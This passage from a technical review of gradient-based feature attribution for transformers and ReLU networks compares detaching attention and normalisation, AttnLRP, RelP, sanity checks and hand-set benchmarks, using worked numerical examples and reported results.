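Here x_i is the vector of token i, and p_ij is the weight it gets when the head updates token j. The head compares a *query* computed from token j with a *key* computed from each token i, and a softmax turns the resulting scores q_ij into positive weights p_ij that add up to 1. The head also multiplies each x_i by a matrix to get a *value*, but this step is linear and doesn't affect the argument.

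Each token therefore affects the output both as part of the average and through the weights, and the gradient includes both effects. Ali and colleagues show that the scores going into the head add up to

Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j.

Cov_j(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores q_ij and the vectors x_i, with the attention weights as probabilities. One covariance comes from the keys and the other from the query. Ali and colleagues state the formula for averages of zero, but it holds without that assumption because both extra terms in their general derivation are already covariances.

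Suppose two tokens are the numbers 2 and 1, and the query is 1. The attention scores are the query times each token, again 2 and 1. The softmax gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the head outputs 1.731. Gradient times input assigns 1.855 and 0.072 to the tokens and 0.197 to the query, for a total of 2.124. This total exceeds the output by 0.393, which is twice the covariance of 0.197.

### Detaching the factors that cause the error

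Ali and colleagues propose fixing this by *detaching* the attention weights and the normalising divisor. The network computes them as usual, but the software treats them as constants when it takes the gradient. In PyTorch this takes one extra call in each attention head and each LayerNorm. The network's output doesn't change, and in their timings an explanation took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017, since there is less to differentiate.

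If the attention weights are treated as constants, an attention head is a linear layer. LayerNorm with a constant divisor is also linear, apart from its learned shift. In the attention example, the tokens now get scores of 1.462 and 0.269, which add up to the output of 1.731, and the query gets 0. For x_1/||x|| at (3, 4), treating the length of 5 as a constant gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

Detaching the norm gives correct scores for a different function. At (3, 4), the detached version of x_1/||x|| is x_1/5, which has the same output as the original there but a different gradient. Its Taylor expansion around zero is exact because it is linear. Doubling the input to (6, 8) doubles the detached function's output to 1.2, while the original function's output stays at 0.6.

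The second feature affects the output only through the divisor, so detaching the divisor gives that feature an attribution of 0. Setting the feature to zero raises the output from 0.6 to 1, so its effect is −0.4, and gradient times input comes close with −0.384. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.6, which matches its attribution under detaching, whereas gradient times input gives 0.384.

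In attention, the explanation loses information about where the model attends. In the example, the head outputs almost exactly 2 with a query of 10 and almost exactly 1 with a query of −10. The query determines which token the head copies, yet its score through this head is zero in both cases. The keys lose their scores in the same way. In a full transformer, the token that supplies the query can still get a score through the skip connection or as a value in some head, but if it matters only because it directs attention elsewhere, the explanation omits it.

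*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) justifies the treatment of normalisation by its choice of root point, expanding the division around zero instead of around the input. The divisor is flat at zero, so each normalised feature depends only on its own input there. However, for x_1/√(||x||² + ε) with ε = 0.00001, the first-order terms at (3, 4) are about 949 and 0, while the output is 0.6. The derivation reaches 0.6 only by dropping the large remainder and rescaling. The expansion supports assigning all the relevance to the first feature, but it doesn't approximate the output.

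### Does detaching work in practice?

Ali and colleagues first compared the summed attributions with the outputs of two transformers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. On the digits, the sums from ordinary gradient times input tended to fall as the output rose. With detaching, the sums followed the output closely, and the researchers attribute the small remaining gaps to bias terms.

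They then tested the scores on several tasks by starting from an empty input and restoring words or atoms, highest-scoring first. A higher average probability for the correct class is better.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
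| Attention detached | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm detached | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both detached | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from detaching LayerNorm. Detaching attention alone slightly lowered the result on two of these four datasets. In a separate test that removed the lowest-scoring words first, detaching attention alone raised the error on a dialogue dataset from 1.57 to 1.69, while detaching both attention and LayerNorm lowered it to 1.48.

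Mehri and colleagues extended the repair to every part of a vision transformer that breaks completeness, and also counted the biases. On 100 ImageNet pictures and seven models, the average error between their totals and the outputs was 0.0, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input, 6.2 for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, and 216.1 for the method of Ali and colleagues.

That last figure is surprising after the close match on film reviews and digits. Biases may explain part of it, since the method leaves them out. The largest error, 1,233, came from EVA2-S, a model with layers that multiply two branches. Ali and colleagues have no rule for such products, so each one can double the total.

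Mehri and colleagues tested which repairs matter by leaving them out one at a time on EVA2-S. They hid the highest-scoring parts of the image first and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell. A higher score on this test is better.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| Without the activation repair | 71.6 |
| Without the bias terms | 71.5 |
| Without the repair for products | 67.0 |
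| Without the attention repair | 65.2 |
| Without the attention and LayerNorm repairs | 61.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 |
| No repairs | 48.0 |

Repairing attention but not LayerNorm gave much worse results than repairing neither, which fits the mixed results for attention alone in the earlier tests. The bias terms are needed for an exact sum but made almost no difference.

All these versions use FullGrad+, which adds up the score maps of every layer and the bias terms. Without biases, such a map would sum to the output times the number of layers, so FullGrad+ isn't complete, although it had the best results in this test. For plain gradient times input, the repairs raised the average over the seven models from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for random scores.

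The repairs did not improve some of Mehri and colleagues' results, although they call the improvement universal. On a dataset of medical X-rays, for example, the repairs lowered the result for gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

### Dividing a product between its factors

Many recent language models compute two branches from the same input and multiply them. In a SwiGLU layer, for example, one branch passes through a SiLU and acts as a gate for the other. Plain gradient times input counts the product once for each branch, so it needs a correction that reduces the total.

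Mehri and colleagues prove that multiplying the gradient through the first branch by a and the gradient through the second by b gives complete scores whenever a and b add up to 1 and each branch is complete on its own. For x_1 · max(0, x_2) at (3, 2), setting both to one half gives scores of 3 and 3. Detaching the first factor gives 0 and 6, and detaching the second gives 6 and 0. Setting a to 2 and b to −1 gives 12 and −6. All four pairs are complete because each adds up to the output, 6.

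Achtibat and colleagues split the credit for a product equally between its two factors. They derive this rule both from a Taylor expansion and from the Shapley value with a zero baseline. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so the two deserve equal credit. By the same argument, each factor in a product of three gets a third.

However, software usually multiplies two factors at a time, so the result of halving depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of x_1x_2x_3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24 and an equal split would give each feature 8. Halving gives the features 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (x_1x_2)x_3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as x_1(x_2x_3).

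A test on two small networks with attention but no softmax confirmed the problem. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients scores were identical.

This matters for tools that work at the level of single operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes one that attaches a propagation rule to each operation in the computation graph instead of to each type of layer. That makes it easier to apply LRP to a new architecture, but the scores may then depend on how a programmer grouped the multiplications.

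### Giving the query a share

If the attention weights get half of the score, that half has to continue through the softmax to the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax around its actual input, which amounts to gradient times input for that step. The score of the matching result q_i becomes

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k)),

where R(p_i) is the score of the attention weight p_i. Each q_i is itself a product of a query and a key, so its score again divides equally between them.

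The rule doesn't preserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N even when all of them are zero. They treat this default as a hidden bias, which absorbs part of the score. In the example with tokens 2 and 1 and a query of 1, the methods give these rounded scores:

| Method | Token 2 | Token 1 | Query | Sum (the output is 1.731) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
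| Gradient times input | 1.855 | 0.072 | 0.197 | 2.124 |
| Attention weights detached | 1.462 | 0.269 | 0 | 1.731 |
| AttnLRP | 0.829 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.964 |

AttnLRP gives the query a small share but leaves 0.767 of the output unassigned. This gap is easiest to judge when the query is zero, because the head then outputs the plain average of its tokens, 1.5. Detaching assigns 1 and 0.5 to the tokens, which is sensible for an average. AttnLRP assigns each token half as much, and the rest goes to the hidden bias.

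The methods make these choices for each part of the network:

| Method | Activation | Product of two branches | Attention weights | Normalising divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient | detached | detached |
| Mehri and colleagues | gate detached | halved | detached | detached |
| Achtibat and colleagues | score passed on whole | halved | score passed on through the softmax | score passed on whole |

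When a step has one main input, as an activation does, passing the whole score back to that input has the same effect as detaching. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that AttnLRP, like the detaching method, can run as gradient times input with a modified gradient. This is simpler and faster than replacing the backward step of every layer.

Recent applications use different rules for the softmax. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) passes scores through it unchanged. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) rejects this because each softmax output depends on all the inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a modified form of gradient times input to estimate which variables influence a forecasting model's prediction.

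### Which treatment of attention is better?

The tests give conflicting results. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the detaching method of Ali and colleagues on three language models. For Llama 2, they removed tokens in order of their scores and measured the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question. Higher is better on both measures.

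| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention and normalisation detached | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP's advantage over detaching is small on Flan-T5 and very large on Mixtral, where detaching did worse than plain gradient times input. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose between sub-networks and contains gated products, so its result reflects more than the treatment of attention. On an image classifier, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and detaching 2.53, but detaching rose to 6.06 once both methods used the γ rule in their linear layers.

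You et al. used a different standard, the change in the output of BERT, an older language model, when one token at a time was hidden. On short film reviews, the correlation with these changes was 0.52 for detached attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Detaching helped most in the middle and later layers.

They suggest that the softmax expansion fails when several matching scores are large but similar, because the weights then look flat and the local derivative is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. But the results were mixed when they removed tokens cumulatively. AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79), and detaching did slightly better on the long ones (6.75 against 6.36).

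Hiding one token measures its effect while all the others remain, and cumulative removal also measures its effect after others have been removed. The two tests will give different results when the same information is available to a head in two places. Neither test directly checks whether the query received the right share of the attribution.

### Predicting the effect of swapping activations

Researchers often use *activation patching* to study what a component of a language model contributes. They run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its activation from another prompt, and record how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the changes at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This is a first-order Taylor expansion around the original run, using the activation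 from the second prompt as the reference instead of zero.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this estimate with one that treats attention weights, normalising divisors and the gates of smooth activations as constants, and halves the gradient passed back through products. The method is tested on 100 pairs of short texts such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A", with the two names swapped in the second version.

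For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, estimates from the ordinary gradient had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects of patching, compared with 0.956 for the modified gradient. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers, and the researchers suggest that attention may need better rules.

Where a detached gradient differs from the true derivative, it must be less accurate for small enough changes. But swapping an activation between prompts is a large change, and the true derivative can predict poorly that far from the original run. Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, had earlier blamed LayerNorm and the large size of some activations for the failures of attribution patching. The result supports detaching as a way to predict the effects of large changes, a use that doesn't depend on completeness.

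### Language models as linear maps

If we detach every nonlinear factor, a language model without biases reduces to one matrix per input token. Golden did this for models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one millionth in 32-bit precision.

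Each matrix is valid for only one input. Golden notes that the matrices change drastically between nearby inputs because the model is strongly curved. A ReLU network without biases also has a matrix for each input, but that matrix is the network's true gradient and stays the same throughout a linear region.

In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) make the same point about attention using a small model with three attention layers, fixed attention weights, skip connections and no biases. In each layer, the products of the attention weights (including the skip connection) and their gradients sum to exactly the output, 0.0955. In a real transformer the attention weights depend on the tokens, so this holds only if they are detached, meaning treated as constants when computing gradients.

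In many transformers, the first layer adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the word. If this sum is the input to the linear map, gradient times input includes a share for the position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that LRP methods for transformers had ignored positional encodings, which breaks completeness and hides the part of the output that depends on word order.

Golden also applied the matrices to inputs other than the ones that produced them. Blending a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix carries some of the phrase's meaning, although Golden presents only a few pilot examples.

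Accurate reconstruction is much weaker evidence about the scores. In SwiGLU layers, Golden detaches the whole gate branch, so the other branch gets the full score. Halving the gradient through the product, or detaching the other branch and the sigmoid inside the gate, would reproduce the output just as accurately but give the tokens different scores.

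## Does a sum that adds up make the explanation right?

Different ways of treating the gates in a language model give different scores with the same exact sum, so the sum can't settle which scores are right. Montavon and colleagues made the same point in 2015 with two deliberately useless maps. One gives every pixel an equal share of the output, and the other gives the whole output to the first pixel. For the two-neuron network

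f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2)

at (3, 2), they give scores of 2.5 and 2.5, and of 5 and 0.

Both maps add up to the output for every image, and neither has negative scores when the output is positive. They therefore meet Montavon and colleagues' formal standard for a heatmap, while gradient times input fails it whenever a score is negative. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can list all the properties of a meaningful heatmap in advance, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

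The sensitivity condition in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem excludes both maps because it requires unused features to score zero. For the function 3x_2 at (4, 1), the equal split gives the unused first feature 1.5, and the other map gives it 3. But more than one method can satisfy sensitivity, as gradient times input (3 and 2) and the Shapley value (3.5 and 1.5) both do in the two-neuron example.

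### More numbers than scores

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted a saliency map to have both completeness and weak dependence. A map is complete in their sense if some formula recovers the network's output from the map's scores and the input. This is broader than the usual definition, which requires the scores to add up to the output. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same throughout a linear region. They wanted this because the network responds to its inputs in the same way everywhere in such a region.

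They proved that no method with one score per input has both properties for piecewise linear functions in general. Within a region, a function of D inputs has the form w · x + b. Specifying it takes D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D. Two different functions must therefore share a map. Somewhere in the region their outputs differ, and no formula can produce both outputs from the same scores and the same input. For example, the gradient is 2 for both 2x and 2x + 1, so it can't tell whether the output at x = 3 is 6 or 7. (The counting argument assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise, one could hide two numbers in the digits of one.)

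This result does not apply to networks without biases, because b is zero in every region and D numbers are enough. In these networks, the plain gradient has both properties, but gradient times input does not. In the two-neuron network, the points (3, 2) and (2, 3) lie in the same region and have the same gradient, (1, 1), yet gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 2 at the first point and 2 and 3 at the second. If the scores themselves have to add up to the output, the conflict remains even without biases, because scores that are constant within a region have a constant sum, while the output varies within the region unless the gradient is zero.

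Srinivas and Fleuret find the resulting behaviour counter-intuitive. Their example is a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The larger attribution shifts from x_2 to x_1, although the slopes are 3 and 1 at all three points. Gradient times input keeps the ratio at 3 to 1 for these points, but at (1.5, 6) it gives 4.5 and 6, ranking x_2 higher despite its smaller slope. Both methods do the arithmetic correctly, but the gradient is a better guide to which feature the output responds to most.

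### Why a score doesn't predict a deletion

Setting a feature to zero does not always lower the output by the feature's score. In the two-neuron network at (3, 2), the second feature has a score of 2, but setting it to zero raises the output from 5 to 6.

As x_2 decreases, the output is at first 3 + x_2, so it falls at the rate the score implies. When x_2 reaches 1.5, the output is 4.5 and the second neuron switches off. The forecast fails below this point because only the first neuron is active and the output is 6 − x_2, which rises to 6 as x_2 goes to zero.

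The score for x_2 is accurate for small changes. Lowering x_2 by a tenth, to 1.8, lowers the output by 0.2, a tenth of the score. The scores are also accurate when both features shrink by the same factor, because the input stays on its ray. Deleting one feature, however, moves the input off the ray and usually out of the linear region.

No complete method could give scores that match the effects of both deletions here. Deleting only the first feature lowers the output by 1, and deleting only the second raises it by 1. These effects add up to 0, while the scores of a complete method must add up to 5.

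The scores don't even determine the direction of the effect of deleting an input. The linear function x_1 + x_2 has the same output, gradient and scores at (3, 2) as the two-neuron network. Deleting x_2 lowers the linear function's output by 2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, do not guarantee that a user can predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs better than by random guessing. The result holds when the model could be any member of a mildly rich class, and avoiding it takes strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data. It also applies when the scores are used to advise people how to change a decision or to find features that a model relies on by mistake. The scores may still predict well for a particular trained network, but only experiments can establish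 that.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted over 95% of the training data.

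Gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the signs changed but the digit's shape was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst who only looked at such a map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

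Multiplying by the input explains much of this. If the background pixels are zero, their scores are zero whatever the weights are, while the strokes of the digit get nonzero scores even from a random gradient. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem, because in a network without biases the scores sum to the network's output just as exactly with random weights as with trained ones.

Outlines can also come from the gradient itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes near an edge, so even a random filter produces a map that traces edges. The network has no biases, so gradient times input sums exactly to its output.

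Researchers have since disagreed about what the test establishes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that a digit stays visible in gradient times input maps of a network trained on randomised data, and proposed a modification that removes the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input. The maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and other methods that don't alter backpropagation then all changed when the weights were randomised. That supports the explanation above, but without the multiplication a method also loses completeness.

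Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of quality, because a method that returned fresh random numbers every time would pass it. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticises the version that starts from the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites that critique and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. When the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, two measures of similarity stayed near 1 for one of the paper's own methods, while a third fell to about 0.5. The result therefore depends on how one compares the maps, as it does for gradient times input.

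Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that every method that meets their requirements may tend to trace edges, because their theorem ties all such methods to gradient times input. Their bound is too loose to establish this for most networks.

### Networks with a known answer

With a trained network, nobody knows for certain what the correct scores are. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network performs one known kind of computation. They derived the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so the benchmark is also a deletion test. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data. The table gives the average squared error over 1,000 inputs and five repetitions, so lower is better.

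| What the network does | Gradient times input, hand-set | Integrated Gradients, hand-set | Gradient times input, trained | Integrated Gradients, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Changes a feature's weight depending on another feature | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.084 |
| Lets some features cancel others | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
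| Treats zero as a meaningful value | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.345 |
| Computes a logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Computes a logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Gradient times input was exactly right on two of the hand-set tasks. On the task with changing weights, it was more accurate than a Shapley value estimate, which had an error of 0.073. Its largest error was on the task where zero is meaningful, because it always gives a feature with the value zero a score of zero. Lee and colleagues attribute its poor results more generally to the gradient describing the network only near the input.

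On the cancellation task, one feature can switch off the neuron that another feature would have activated. The gradient through that neuron is then zero, so both features get a score of zero. This can happen without biases too. For max(0, x_1 − x_2) at (2, 3), the output and both scores are 0, so the sum is exact. But deleting x_2 raises the output to 2, so the scores don't reflect how x_2 cancels the effect of x_1. The Shapley estimate had a much lower error on this task, 0.055, because it is computed from many combinations of features.

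The trained networks don't follow the intended rules perfectly, so some of the error in those columns may not come from the explanation method. But the error for OR was far smaller on the trained networks than on the hand-set ones, whose abrupt changes may exaggerate the method's weakness.

Lee and colleagues also trained an image classifier to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information about the shape, 95.5% of the gradient times input scores fell on the shape. When certain shapes mostly appeared on certain backgrounds, so that the classifier could use the background as a shortcut, the share dropped to 49.7%. Integrated Gradients gave similar figures, 94.9% and 53.1%. Gradient times input worked well for detecting when the classifier relied on the background.

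Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each one detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. They measured how often an explanation ranks an atom from the group above an atom outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Gradient times input averaged 0.971, the same as Integrated Gradients. Matuszek and colleagues then changed the last step of the networks so that the output can't exceed 1. The networks still made the right predictions, but gradient times input fell to 0.500 while Integrated Gradients rose to 0.999.

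The new last step contains terms of the form max(0, 1 − p), where p is at least 1 if the group is present. The ReLU is then off or at its kink, so the computed gradient is zero for every atom. The scores add up to 0 although the output is 1, so checking the sum would reveal the failure. With the original last step, the networks multiply several quantities and have negative biases, so nothing guarantees that the scores add up to the output. Yet those scores ranked the atoms almost perfectly. A correct sum is therefore not necessary for a good ranking. It is not sufficient either, because Montavon and colleagues' useless maps add up without ranking anything.

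Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The original last step takes a maximum over the atoms, so if a molecule contains the group twice, only one copy receives a gradient. The benchmark counts both copies as correct, but deleting one might not change the output.

The results were worse on a more conventional graph network, which Matuszek and colleagues built to detect fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.708, while the plain gradient scored 0.788. This network represents oxygen internally as a list of zeros, so gradient times input assigns the oxygen atoms zero attribution even though the prediction depends on them. Matuszek and colleagues caution against using the benchmark to rank methods. A network with hand-set weights can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in trained networks.

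Neither benchmark is limited to positively homogeneous networks, where the attributions are guaranteed to sum to the network's output. The patch-deletion experiments by Hesse and colleagues give more direct evidence about these networks, since removing the biases generally brought the attribution scores closer to the effects of deletion.

### The case for gradient times input

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs one backward pass and has no settings to tune. For each network, Matuszek and colleagues ran it on up to 10,000 molecules with the group of atoms and 10,000 without, but Shapley estimates took so much computation that they were limited to 100 of each. Methods that learn their explanations were harder to use. PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to score the bonds, succeeded in only one of seven runs on a simple task, even with the best settings from a search.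 For GNNExplainer, which searches for an important part of the molecule, Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none gave the correct answer.

A simple method also leaves less room for programming mistakes. In one test by Lee and colleagues, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 because Captum, the library they used, applied a normalising step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Gradient times input had no error on the same test.

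Some researchers still prefer to compute gradients along a path, although it takes more computation. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, study how hidden neurons contribute to an image classifier's output. They consider activation times gradient prone to noise, so they use Integrated Gradients with ten steps instead. They also value its completeness, which lets them add up the contributions within a channel to get the channel's net effect. On a network without biases and with a zero baseline, the two methods would give the hidden neurons the same scores, so Integrated Gradients would not remove any noise.

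On such a network, the scores also have an exact meaning that doesn't depend on any benchmark. Suppose both features of the two-neuron network rise together from zero to (3, 2). Throughout, the output gains one unit for each unit that either feature rises, so the first feature's rise adds 3 to the output and the second's adds 2. Someone who wants the effect of deleting a feature can delete it and run the network again, although doing this for every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture would take 50,176 runs.
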